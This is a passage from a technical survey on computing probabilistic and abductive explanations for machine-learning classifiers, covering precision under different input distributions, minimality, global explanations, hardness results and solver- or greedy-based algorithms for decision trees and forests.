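Gorji and Rubin found a stranger case in tic-tac-toe, where X had won with three in the top row. Once they added the rule that players take turns, one valid explanation left out the winning row entirely. It was that three particular squares were empty and O held the bottom right corner. Each line through that corner includes one of the empty squares, so O could have won only with three other squares, which would have taken four moves in total. With three squares empty, O had made at most three. Since the game was over and the board wasn't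 full, X must have won.

Under any distribution in which features are correlated, a probabilistic explanation can cite a feature that the model ignores. If the model uses only income and 95 per cent of account holders earn enough to be approved, "has a bank account" explains an approval with a precision of 0.95. Under a uniform or product distribution, fixing a feature that the model ignores never changes the precision. A realistic distribution is therefore better for predicting the model's decisions, but a distribution with independent features is safer for finding out which features the model used.

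### The cost of recognising realistic inputs

Marques-Silva notes that explanations of decision trees remain easy to compute when the constraints on inputs are simple rules, in which a list of conditions implies one conclusion. But nobody can write down rules for what counts as a realistic photograph, so the usual solution is to train a second model to detect realistic inputs.

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) prove in *Hard to Explain* that explaining a classifier together with a detector is generally at least as hard as explaining the detector. The table gives their results for neural network detectors. Their results for trees cover a slightly wider class of decision diagrams.

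| Task | Tree alone | Tree and detector | Linear model alone | Linear model and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete | P | Σ2p-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the class? | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| How many completions change the class? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Checking whether a set of features has realistic exceptions can require a search through everything the detector might accept, even when the classifier is very simple. Suppose the classifier puts the instance in one class and every other input in the other. The set then has no realistic exceptions only if the detector rejects every completion except the instance.

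The difficulty of computing an explanation therefore depends heavily on the type of detector. If the classifier and the detector are both decision trees, a program can attach a copy of one to each leaf of the other and explain the combined tree, which is still manageably small. Two linear models don't combine into one linear model. Finding the smallest change that alters a linear model's decision is easy, but it becomes NP-hard when a second linear model determines which inputs are realistic.

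These are worst-case results for detectors that output yes or no, and they do not rule out efficient methods for probability distributions. Wang and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a distribution and a measure that work well with tree models.

### When the applicants change

Suppose that last year 10 per cent of applicants with enough income had debts and no guarantor. The explanation "The income sufficed" then had a precision of 0.90. This year interest rates rise, more people have debts, and the share grows to 25 per cent. The precision falls to 0.75, although the model hasn't changed. The explanation could contribute to the shift, since people who hear that income is enough may apply without looking for a guarantor.

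A high precision threshold also protects against moderate shifts in the mix of applicants. If no type of applicant among those who match the explanation becomes more than c times as common, the share of exceptions grows by at most a factor of c. If c is 3, a precision of 0.98 stays at or above 0.94, while a precision of 0.90 could fall to 0.70.

Constraints can fail more suddenly. If the lender starts to accept applications from people with debts and no guarantor, an explanation that had no exceptions may have many the next day. Only an abductive explanation over all inputs is guaranteed to hold however the applicants change, and even that guarantee ends when the lender retrains the model.

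### Evidence for choosing a distribution

A lender can test whether a distribution is realistic by collecting many explanations with a claimed precision of 0.95, finding new applicants who match them, and counting how often the model gives those applicants the predicted class. If the rate is only 80 per cent, the distribution is wrong for this purpose. The lender needs to pool the explanations because few new applicants will match any one of them. Using applicants from a later year also shows how quickly the claims go out of date.

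Constraints need a different kind of evidence. A constraint that follows from a definition or from the lender's own procedures deserves more trust than one that has only held in the data so far. A single real applicant who violates a constraint is enough to reject it.

No such test can justify ignoring rare inputs when someone has a motive to produce them. A fraudster will look for the exception even if honest applicants rarely match it, so past frequencies are a poor guide to how often it will occur. This favours a guarantee that covers all inputs, or at least all those the system would accept.

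When computing precision takes little computation, as it does for a single tree, the lender can also try several plausible distributions to see whether the choice matters. For the approved applicant, the precision of {income} ranges from 0.19 to 1 depending on the distribution.

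## Why adding a feature can lower the probability

Fixing another feature can lower precision, even when everyone agrees on the distribution. Certainty is monotone, meaning that features which guarantee a decision still guarantee it when more features are fixed. In the loan tree, with all eight applicants equally common, fixing the approved applicant's income gives a precision of 3/4, and fixing debts as well lowers it to 1/2.

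This happens because debts count against approval. Among applicants with enough income, everyone without debts gets the loan, but only half of those with debts do. The precision of {income} is the average of these two rates, 1 and 1/2. Adding the fact that the applicant has debts leaves only the lower rate, 1/2.

For any classifier, while a feature is free, the precision is a weighted average of the rates for its possible values. Fixing the feature replaces that average with the rate for the instance's own value, which may be higher or lower. If the precision is already 1, fixing another feature can't lower it, because an average of rates is 1 only if every rate is 1.

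Bassan and colleagues give an example with two features. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant with a guarantor but no high income gets the loan. With nothing fixed, the precision is 3/4. Fixing the lack of a high income lowers it to 1/2.

### When no single removal works

Fixing debts lowers precision in the loan tree because debts never help an applicant. Arenas and colleagues give a different tree, in which no feature is always helpful or always harmful. It has three features that can be on or off, and it outputs yes unless exactly two are on. The instance has all three on, so the output is yes.

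| Fixed features | Completions | Answer yes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| any one | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| any two | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the threshold δ is 5/8. The full set of features and the empty set both qualify, but removing any one feature from the full set lowers the precision to 1/2. A program that removes one feature at a time never reaches the empty set, because every set in between fails.

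The full set is a *locally minimal* explanation here, meaning that it qualifies but stops qualifying if any single feature is removed. It is not subset-minimal, because the empty set, a proper subset, also qualifies. For abductive explanations, the two properties are equivalent.

For a linear classifier whose yes/no features vary independently, every locally minimal explanation is also subset-minimal. Removing a feature that works against the class never lowers the precision, so a locally minimal explanation contains no such feature. Removing a feature that supports the class never raises the precision. So if each single removal takes the precision below δ, removing several features can't bring it back to δ.

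This argument also covers the loan tree, where income and a guarantor can only help and debts can only hurt. It fails for the tree of Arenas and colleagues because each feature's effect depends on the others. Switching a feature on changes the answer from yes to no if exactly one of the other two features is on, and from no to yes if both are.

### What deletion can still guarantee

If the deletion algorithm tests for precision instead of certainty, a single pass may not even produce a locally minimal explanation. The table shows such a run for the approved applicant at a threshold of 3/4.

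| Feature taken out | Still fixed | Precision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| guarantor | income, debts | 1/2 | put back |
| debts | income, guarantor | 1 | leave out |
| income | guarantor | 1/2 | put back |

The algorithm returns {income, guarantor}, although {income} alone reaches 3/4. The guarantor was necessary only while debts were also fixed, and the algorithm never tried removing the guarantor again.

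Izza and colleagues describe a single pass of this kind as a way to compute a locally minimal explanation, but this run is a counterexample. For abductive explanations, Arenas and colleagues restart the deletion loop after every successful removal and stop only when no single removal works. With a precision test, that version guarantees local minimality, but it needs up to 210 checks for 20 features, compared with 20 for a single pass.

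Testing the sets that leave out one feature is enough to show that an abductive explanation is subset-minimal, but for a probabilistic explanation a program may have to check every proper subset, because adding a feature can lower the probability. A probabilistic explanation that passes only the one-feature test is locally minimal. It still has the precision that the user asked for, but it may be longer than necessary. Izza and colleagues rarely found a difference between locally minimal and subset-minimal explanations in their experiments.

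### Are these the features that matter?

People are likely to read an explanation as a list of the features that mattered, which is roughly right for an abductive explanation. Each listed feature rules out some exception that the others allow, and no change to the remaining features can change the class while the listed ones stay fixed. But other abductive explanations of the same decision may list different features.

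The reading is much less safe for probabilistic explanations. In the tree of Arenas and colleagues, switching off any one of the three features would change the answer, yet the only subset-minimal explanation at a threshold of δ = 5/8 is the empty set, which seems to suggest that no feature matters. The locally minimal explanation lists all three features, although none is needed to meet the threshold. If δ rises slightly above 5/8, the smallest explanation jumps from no features to three.

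A feature that the explanation omits may have counted against the decision. Suppose three in four people with enough income get the loan, but only half of those who also have debts get it. A new applicant who has enough income and knows they have debts would be wrong to rely on the 3/4 figure. Learning about further features can never undermine an abductive explanation.

A probabilistic explanation is therefore safer to read as a statement that most people who share these features get this class. The lender could also check each omitted feature by fixing it at the applicant's value and recomputing the precision. It could then add that the applicant's debts made approval less likely. This check takes one more calculation per omitted feature, but it can miss features that matter only in combination.

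### Averaging over all inputs

Fixing debts lowers the precision for the approved applicant but raises it for others. The table compares all four applicants with enough income.

| Applicant | Decision | Precision of {income} | Precision of {income, debts} |
|---|---|---|---|
| debts, guarantor | approved | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| debts, no guarantor | refused | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| no debts, guarantor | approved | 3/4 | 1 |
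| no debts, no guarantor | approved | 3/4 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The tree refuses everyone with a low income, so the precision for those four applicants is 1 in both cases. Over all eight applicants, the average precision rises from 0.8125 to 0.875.

A global explanation is a set of features judged by this average. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers it, for any classifier and any distribution. With two classes, the proof is short. Take a group of inputs that share the same values on the fixed features, and let q be the share that the classifier approves. A share q of the group then has precision q, and a share 1 − q has precision 1 − q. The group's average precision is

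A(q) = q² + (1 − q)².

This is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point, 1/2, at q = 1/2. Fixing another yes/no feature splits the group into two parts. Let their shares of the group be P₁ and P₀, and their approval rates q₁ and q₀. Then q = P₁q₁ + P₀q₀. Because the curve is convex, the average of its values at q₁ and q₀ is at least its value at q. The exact gain is

P₁A(q₁) + P₀A(q₀) − A(q) = 2P₁P₀(q₁ − q₀)²,

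which can't be negative. For applicants with enough income, debts split the group into halves with approval rates of 1/2 and 1, so the gain is 2 × ½ × ½ × (½)² = 0.125, as in the table. The difference in approval rates is squared, so it doesn't matter whether the feature helps or hurts any particular applicant.

Averaging also removes the dip in the tree that answers yes unless exactly two features are on.

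| Number of fixed features | Precision for the instance with all three on | Average precision over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

### Gains that grow

The gains in the last column of that table are about 0.03, 0.06 and 0.375. Bassan and colleagues prove that average precision is *supermodular* when features are independent, which means the gain from adding a feature never shrinks as the set grows. If a feature helps some inputs and hurts others, these effects can cancel while the remaining features are free. Fixing more features separates the inputs, so the effects no longer cancel.

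This holds only if the features are independent. Suppose a model uses only income, and applicants fall into these groups: 40 per cent have a low income and no bank account, 20 per cent have a low income and an account, 10 per cent have enough income and no account, and 30 per cent have enough income and an account. Fixing the account first raises the average precision from 0.52 to 0.60, because applicants with an account are more likely to have enough income. Once income is fixed, also fixing the account does not change the precision.

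Average precision never falls as features are added, so deletion can again find a subset-minimal explanation. For a decision tree with independent features, a program can compute the average from pairs of leaves with the same class. For each pair, it calculates the probability that two random inputs agreeing on the fixed features reach those leaves. If a dataset serves as the distribution, the program can instead compare pairs of rows, about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 rows. Comparing rows works for any model that classifies inputs quickly, including neural networks, and doesn't require independent features.

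The corresponding problem for a single instance is hard. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm always finds a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation for a decision tree. Bassan and colleagues extend this result to neural networks and tree ensembles, even with a dataset of one row. However, their proof copies the values of the free features from that row, whereas their definition of precision counts only rows that match the instance on the fixed features. The proof therefore doesn't establish how hard the problem is under that definition.

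They also show that a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the feature with the largest gain, finds a global explanation whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. The constant depends on the size of the dataset. The result assumes that the features are independent, which severely limits its use, because features are exactly independent in a dataset only if every combination of their values appears in some row. With 1,000 rows, at most nine yes/no features can vary, and a program could find the smallest explanation by trying all 512 subsets.

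A global explanation also doesn't necessarily identify one definite set of important features. At a threshold of 1, there is only one subset-minimal global explanation, but it contains every feature that ever affects the class, which may be all of them. At lower thresholds, there can be a huge number. For example, if a classifier takes a majority vote of 21 yes/no features, every set of 11 features has the same average precision by symmetry. At a suitable threshold, all 352,716 of these sets are subset-minimal global explanations.

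### Searching for combinations

Koriche and Bounia look for the set of at most k features with the highest average precision. They assume that the features are independent and that every combination of values is possible, and they need only black-box access to the classifier. Their method uses Fourier analysis, which here means writing the classifier as a sum of terms, each involving a particular set of features.

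The tree of Arenas and colleagues shows how this works. Write 1 for on and −1 for off, and likewise 1 for yes and −1 for no. Then

f = ¼ − ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + ¼(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + ¾x₁x₂x₃.

The square of a term's coefficient is its *energy*, and the energies of all the terms add up to 1. Koriche and Bounia prove that the average precision of a set K is

(1 + the total energy of the terms that use only features in K) / 2.

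For the first two features, these terms are the constant, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, each with an energy of 1/16. The average precision is (1 + 4/16) / 2 = 0.625, as before. The last feature adds so much because the term that combines all three features has an energy of 9/16. Average precision can't fall when a feature is added, because the larger set includes all the terms of the smaller one and energies are never negative.

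Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the terms with high energy. The program divides the terms into branches according to the features they contain, estimates each branch's energy from queries to the classifier, and drops branches with too little. The energies add up to 1, so only a limited number of branches can survive.
2. Drop every feature whose terms, counting only those with at most k features, have little energy in total.
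3. Try all sets of up to k of the remaining features and choose the one with the most energy.

With probability at least 1 − γ, the result's average precision is within ε of the best possible for that size. The running time grows moderately with the total number of features but very quickly with k, so the method is practical only for short explanations.

### How much better than a greedy search?

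Koriche and Bounia compared their algorithm with a greedy search on classifiers designed to mislead greedy searches. In one test, the class depended on whether an even number of the features in a hidden set were on. As with the two-feature classifier of Blanc and colleagues, a greedy search has no basis for choosing one feature over another. It found the hidden set in 7 of the 120 runs with two or more hidden features, while their algorithm found it in all 120.

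Another test added a decoy feature that improved the average precision on its own. The greedy search chose the decoy and, in 28 of the 30 runs that allowed at least three features, stopped at an average precision of 0.75. The new algorithm reached 1 in all its runs.

The difference was much smaller on real data. Koriche and Bounia converted nine datasets with 8 to 20 features to yes/no form and trained neural networks on them. For each dataset and each explanation size from one to five, they ran both methods six times. The new algorithm found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, and the greedy search found it in 211. The table gives the results for five of the datasets, along with the best set of three features.

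| Dataset | Best three features | Their average precision | Best set found: new algorithm | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | clump thickness, cell shape, chromatin | 0.861 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Tic-tac-toe | centre and two corners | 0.674 | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| COMPAS | age over 31, age under 25, prior offences | 0.862 | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Mushroom | odour, gill size, stalk surface | 0.765 | 24 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
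| Credit-G | current account, loan duration, savings | 0.753 | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

On these five datasets, the new algorithm missed the best set by at most 0.004, and the greedy search by at most 0.018. With five features, the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes, and the greedy search took less than a second. For most of these classifiers, the small improvement would hardly justify the extra time.

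The case for the new algorithm is stronger when consistency matters. It returned the same set in all six runs for every dataset and size, whereas the greedy search did so in only 24 of 45 cases. A lender that publishes its main criteria wouldn't want them to change each time it runs the program.

The formal guarantee contributed little to these results. Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35, although average precision with two classes can only range from 0.5 to 1. They also used a hundredth of the samples their proof requires. They report that with about 60 features, a run takes several hours and the energy is spread so thinly that no feature remains after the second step. In that case the guarantee holds only because ε is larger than any possible improvement.

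### What the average hides from an applicant

A global explanation lists features without their values. In the Credit-G result, the current account, the loan's duration and savings are the three best features for predicting the model's decisions on average. A refused applicant can't learn from this which of the three caused the refusal, or whether any of them counted in the applicant's favour.

A set of features chosen for its high average precision may leave out the feature that mattered most in a particular case. In the loan tree, {income, debts} and {income, guarantor} both have an average precision of 0.875, the highest for any two features, so a lender could publish either pair as its main criteria. But for the approved applicant with debts and a guarantor, {income, debts} has a precision of only 1/2, while {income, guarantor} guarantees approval.

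A high average precision limits how many applicants can have a low precision. If the average is 0.95, at most one applicant in ten can have a precision of 1/2 or less. For Credit-G, where the average is 0.753, the limit is almost half of all applicants.

The average also gives little weight to people whose decisions are unusual for their group. If the lender approves 90 per cent of the people who share certain features, the group's average precision is 0.82. The precision is only 0.1 for the people it refuses, who are probably the most likely to ask for an explanation.

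The lender could tell each applicant the precision of the published features in their own case, which takes only one calculation rather than a search for a new explanation. If the precision is low, the applicant knows that the published criteria don't explain the decision and can ask for an individual explanation.

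## What can be computed for tree models

A decision tree is one of the few models for which a program can calculate precision exactly and quickly. Every input follows one path to one leaf, so the completions of a set of fixed features divide among the leaves without overlap. With yes/no features, the program can count them in three steps:

1. Take each leaf that carries the instance's class. If a fixed feature contradicts the path to that leaf, no completion reaches it, and its count is 0.
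2. Otherwise, count the free features that the path does not test. If there are m of them, 2^m completions reach the leaf.
3. Add up the counts and divide by the total number of completions.

The loan tree has two leaves that approve. The path to one requires enough income and no debts, and the path to the other requires enough income, debts and a guarantor. The counts below are for the approved applicant who has all three features.

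| Fixed features | Reach the "no debts" leaf | Reach the "debts, guarantor" leaf | All completions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3/8 |
| income | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3/4 |
| income, debts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| income, guarantor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If features have more than two values, the program multiplies the numbers of values that each path allows. Izza and colleagues give an example with two four-valued features and one two-valued feature. Fixing only the two-valued feature leaves 16 completions. Three paths to the right class cover 3, 3 and 9 of them, so the precision is 15/16.

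Bounia and Koriche (2023) show in *Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization* that the time for one such count is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of fixed features. Checking a proposed explanation is therefore easy, but finding the best one is hard because a tree over 60 features has more than 10¹⁸ sets of features to choose from. The search for a small probabilistic explanation is NP^PP-complete for Boolean circuits and NP-complete for trees, where counting is no longer a source of difficulty.

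### Why a smallest explanation is hard to find

At δ = 1, a smallest explanation is a smallest set of features whose fixed values contradict every path to another class. Finding this set is a form of set cover, the NP-hard problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible from a given collection.

Arenas and colleagues prove that finding a smallest explanation of a tree's decision is NP-hard for every fixed δ above 0, so allowing exceptions does not make the search easier. They show that a fast algorithm for δ = 0.9, for example, could also be used to solve the problem at δ = 1.

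The proof builds a larger tree around any tree T. The larger tree begins with a filter, a chain of new features that passes almost exactly 90 per cent of inputs to a copy of T and rejects the rest. For example, to pass 12 of 32 inputs, a filter needs one leaf that receives eight inputs and another that receives four. Fixing the instance's values on the filter's features can't raise the precision, so the precision of a set in the larger tree is at most about 0.9 times its precision in T.

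Suppose T has ten features. A set that is sufficient in T has a precision just under 0.9 in the larger tree. Any other set fails on at least one of at most 1,024 completions in T, which limits its precision to about 0.8991. A second chain of new features raises precision slightly, enough to bring the sufficient sets to 0.9 but not the others. A set of at most k features therefore reaches 0.9 only if T has a sufficient set of at most k features.

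### Why even a subset-minimal explanation is hard

Deleting features one at a time quickly finds a subset-minimal abductive explanation of a tree's decision. But when the probability threshold is below 1, this method can miss a smaller explanation that requires removing several features at once. Arenas and colleagues build on this to prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm always finds a subset-minimal explanation at such thresholds.

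The proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a network of people contains k people who all know each other. Each person becomes a yes/no feature, and the instance has "yes" for everyone. The proof then uses a list of short conditions on these features and a tree that tests one of them. The tree uses some extra free features to pick a condition at random, and answers yes if that condition holds. The precision of a set of features is the expected share of conditions that hold.

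The conditions make the effect of freeing features depend on who knows whom. If the program frees s people who all know each other, the expected number of conditions that hold changes by s(s − k)/4. If any two of them are strangers, a large penalty makes the change negative. For k = 5, the changes are:

| People freed, all acquainted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected conditions | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |

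Freeing one to four people always lowers the precision. Freeing five restores it, but only if all five know each other. To tell whether a smaller set is as precise as the original, a program has to find out whether such a group exists.

The threshold δ in this proof depends on the network, so the result covers the case where δ is part of the input. The 2022 paper leaves open whether the task is also hard for a fixed threshold, such as 0.95.

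### How badly an approximation can fail

A user might accept an explanation somewhat longer than the smallest one. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proves that no efficient program can guarantee even a very rough approximation. For any fixed ε above 0, and trees over n features, such a program can't reliably distinguish between two situations:

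- some set of at most n^ε features has a precision of at least 1 − ε;
- every set with a precision of at least ε has at least n − n^ε features.

With 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, ten features would be enough for a precision of 0.75 in the first situation, while in the second even a precision of 0.25 would require 9,990 features. The theorem is about how the problem scales, so it doesn't rule out a good program for trees of one particular size.

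The proof begins with a tree that outputs no when every feature is "yes". Some features are then fixed at "yes" and the rest are set at random. Kozachinskiy shows that it is hard to tell whether the highest achievable probability of a yes output is close to 1 or close to 0. The proof then adds a much larger group of new features and a rule that the output is also yes whenever all the new features are "yes".

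Every feature of the instance is "yes", so its class is yes. If the original features can make a yes likely, they provide a short explanation. Otherwise, the explanation has to fix nearly all the new features, because each one left free halves the chance that the new rule applies.

This result assumes that SAT has no quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far slower than an exponential. Kozachinskiy joined Arenas and colleagues as a co-author of the 2025 journal version of their paper, which also includes inapproximability results.

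### Trees for which the search is easy

These proofs rely on trees that test the same features in many branches. Arenas and colleagues measure this with the *split number*. For each node, they count the features that appear both in its subtree (the node and everything below it) and elsewhere in the tree. The split number is the largest of these counts. The loan tree tests each feature once, so its split number is 0.

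When the split number is small, a program can find a smallest explanation by working upwards from the leaves. For each part of the tree, it records the highest precision that it can reach with no fixed features, with one, with two, and so on. For the approved applicant, the records are:

| Part of the tree | None fixed | One fixed | Two fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| guarantor test | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| debts test and everything below it | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
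| whole tree | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1 |

The program calculates each row from the one above. If it may fix only one feature in the whole tree, for example, it can fix income and keep the precision of 3/4 from the debts test. It can instead fix the guarantor and leave income free, but the precision is then only 1/2 because half of all applicants have too little income. The last row gives the size of a smallest explanation at every threshold.

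If two branches share a feature, the program has to make the same choice in both, so it keeps a separate record for every combination of choices about the shared features. Three shared features give eight combinations, and 20 give more than a million. Large trees learned from data often test the same feature in many branches, so this method probably helps most with small trees.

The other easy case is a *monotone classifier*, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from yes to no. The loan tree is monotone if the lender records "has no debts" instead of "has debts". Arenas and colleagues prove that locally minimal explanations of monotone classifiers are always subset-minimal, as they are for linear ones. Deletion with restarts therefore finds a subset-minimal explanation at any threshold, if the program can count completions efficiently. Finding a smallest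 explanation is still hard for monotone trees at δ = 1, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether it is hard at other fixed thresholds.

*Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a smallest probabilistic explanation in time that grows exponentially only with the number of leaves in the class that has fewer of them. Features that appear in the same way on the paths to all these leaves are interchangeable, so the algorithm mostly has to decide how many of each type to fix. This could suit a fraud detector with thousands of features but only a few leaves that report fraud. The paper also gives similar results for decision lists with few rules.

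A user who wants only very short explanations can also check every set of features up to a size limit. A tree over 60 features has about six million sets of at most five features, and checking each one takes a single quick count. This soon becomes impractical as the limit rises, and the hardness proofs of Arenas and colleagues suggest that no algorithm avoids the problem entirely.

### Giving the search to a solver

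Solvers can often handle NP-complete problems of practical size, so two teams have encoded the search as input for one. Arenas and colleagues use a SAT solver. At δ = 1, their formula has a variable for each feature, recording whether it is fixed, and one for each node, recording whether any completion can reach it. From a reachable node, completions can follow both branches if the feature tested there is free, but only the branch the instance takes if it is fixed. The formula requires that no completion reach a leaf of another class and that at most k features be fixed.

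When δ is below 1, the formula also has to add up the leaf counts in binary and compare the sum with the number of completions that the threshold requires. With 100 free features, these numbers can have about 100 binary digits. This formula can grow with the tree's size times the square of the number of features, whereas the formula for δ = 1 grows roughly in proportion to the tree's size.

Izza and colleagues use an SMT solver, which handles whole numbers directly. It searches for the largest set of free features for which at least a share δ of all completions reach leaves of the right class. To test whether a locally minimal set is also subset-minimal, they add constraints that keep the free features free and require at least one more to be freed. If no solution exists, the set is subset-minimal.

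They ran this search and a single deletion pass on the seven trees from the Anchors audit, again using the uniform distribution. The trees were at most 16 levels deep. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations for five of them.

| Dataset | Tests on the path | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess) | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
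| adult | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| letter | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| soybean | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |

Allowing up to 10 per cent exceptions removed two thirds of the features on spambase but only 6 per cent on letter. The number of classes may explain much of this difference. The three datasets with the largest relative savings, spambase, chess and adult, have two classes each, while the other four have at least six. When a feature is freed in a tree that recognises 26 letters, the completions can scatter over many classes, so precision may fall quickly.

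On the adult dataset, removing redundant tests from the path shortened the explanation more than accepting exceptions did. Paths averaged 10.7 tests, some of which may repeat a feature, while abductive explanations averaged 6.8 features. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 shortened them by only another 1.2 features on average. *On Explaining Decision Trees* shows that a path can be arbitrarily longer than an abductive explanation, so when a path is too long, it makes sense to remove its redundant tests before accepting exceptions.

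The hardness theorems had little effect at this scale, and deletion is good enough for almost any purpose on trees like these. The solver took between 0.3 and 18 seconds on average, depending on the dataset and threshold. Deletion averaged at most 0.01 seconds, and its explanations were on average at most 0.2 features longer than the solver's. In most tests, all of its explanations were subset-minimal, and the share never fell below 96.4 per cent.

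Both methods considered only features on the instance's own path, so their "smallest" explanations may not be the smallest overall. A shorter explanation may use a feature that the path never tests. *Enhancing the Intelligibility of Boolean Decision Trees* (Bounia, 2024) gives an example with another loan tree. The path for one approved applicant tests for a permanent contract, an age below 40 and an income above 35,000, and an explanation limited to these conditions needs all three. But two conditions, a permanent contract and a repaid previous loan, also guarantee approval. The true savings from a lower threshold could therefore differ from those in the table.

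### A greedy search that counts mistakes

Bounia and Koriche look for the most precise set of at most k features, as they do in their later work on global explanations. They prove that finding this set is NP-hard for trees, even when the features must come from a given abductive explanation.

Their approximation relies on the number of *mistakes*, meaning completions that get a different class. Precision can fall when the program fixes another feature, but the number of mistakes can't rise, because fixing a feature only removes completions. For the approved loan applicant, the numbers are:

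| Fixed features | Mistakes | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 8 |
| income | 1 | 4 |
| guarantor | 2 | 4 |
| income, debts | 1 | 2 |
| income, guarantor | 0 | 2 |

The mistake count is also supermodular for any classifier. Adding a feature never increases the count, and the reduction never gets larger as the set grows. For example, fixing the guarantor first removes three mistakes, but fixing it after income removes only one, because fixing income has already removed the other two.

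Sets of the same size have the same number of completions, so the one with the fewest mistakes has the highest precision. Greedy descent starts with all candidate features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal adds the fewest mistakes. It stores the set it reaches at each size and returns the most precise one with at most k features. Greedy ascent works in the opposite direction.

The guarantee for greedy descent depends on how much less useful a feature becomes when the program fixes it last instead of first. Of the candidates income and guarantor, the drop is larger for guarantor, which removes three mistakes when fixed first and one when fixed last. The theorem then limits the error (1 minus the precision) to about 3.2 times the lowest possible error. If some feature removes only a tenth as many mistakes when fixed last, the factor is about 900, and the guarantee is almost useless.

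In practice the greedy methods did much better than this. Bounia and Koriche compared them with the SAT encoding of Arenas and colleagues on trees for 25 datasets, with a stated limit of seven features. They explained up to 150 instances per dataset and gave the solver 30 minutes for each. The table shows four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Average path | Error: greedy descent | Error: SAT | Average SAT time |
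|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine | 9.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 36 s |
| fetal health | 11.3 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 931 s |
| contraceptive | 10.8 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 1,096 s |
| farm ads | 23.2 | 0.13 | no result | |

The greedy methods always finished in less than 0.1 seconds. On the ten datasets where the solver never ran out of time, greedy descent's average error exceeded the solver's by at most 0.01, and greedy ascent's by at most 0.02. On seven others, the solver sometimes stopped early, and its explanations were less precise than the greedy ones. The solver produced nothing on the remaining eight, the largest of which, Farm ads, has a tree with 54,877 features.

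Some of the errors look too high to be optimal for a limit of seven features. On the glass dataset, the paths averaged 5.4 features, and fixing every feature on a path reduces the error to zero. Yet all three methods produced explanations with about two features and an average error of 0.26. The paper doesn't explain this, so its results support the claim that the methods agree more strongly than the claim that short explanations of these trees must be imprecise.

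The figures are also hard to compare with those of Izza and colleagues, who reached a precision of 0.96 on spambase with 3.7 features, while greedy descent had an error of 0.23 with almost seven. This is because the trees were different and Bounia and Koriche treat every test in the tree as a separate yes/no feature. "Age over 30" and "age over 40" then vary independently, so the completions include impossible cases, such as people who are over 40 but not over 30.

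In a follow-up, Bounia tested a simpler greedy method that repeatedly adds whichever feature gives the highest precision. When it chose from the features on the path, its precision was within 0.006 of the solver's on average for 16 of 18 datasets. The gaps on the other two were 0.08 and 0.12, but the solver averaged about 20 minutes on both, with a 30-minute limit, so it may have stopped before finding the best set.

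### Random forests and boosted trees

Path counting works for a single tree because each input reaches exactly one leaf. In a forest, an input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the class depends on the combination. A forest of 100 trees with 50 leaves each has about 10¹⁷⁰ combinations of leaves. Many are impossible because their leaves impose contradictory conditions on the input, but no efficient method is known for identifying them in general.

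For forests, even checking a set for certainty is hard. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) connect many of their hardness proofs to the simpler question of whether a model puts all inputs in the same class. For a single tree, a program can answer this by checking whether all the leaves that inputs can reach have the same class. For a forest, the question is as hard as SAT, as a short construction shows.

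A forest of decision trees can encode a logical formula made of m clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause gets a small tree that votes yes if the clause is true, and another m − 1 trees always vote no. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m, so the forest answers yes only if every clause is true. For an input that gets a no, the empty set is sufficient only if the formula can never be true. The precision of the empty set is the share of inputs that make the formula false, so calculating it exactly is as hard as counting the formula's solutions.

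Finding a smallest explanation is harder still. For a single tree, the problem is NP-complete at δ = 1, but *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* notes that it is Σ2p-hard for random forests. With forests, both searching for a good set and checking each candidate are difficult.

Solvers can still provide abductive explanations for many real ensembles. For boosted trees, Chagas and colleagues write the model and the instance's fixed values as formulas with linear arithmetic, and a solver checks whether these formulas imply the predicted class. The deletion algorithm needs one such query per feature instead of a quick check of the paths.

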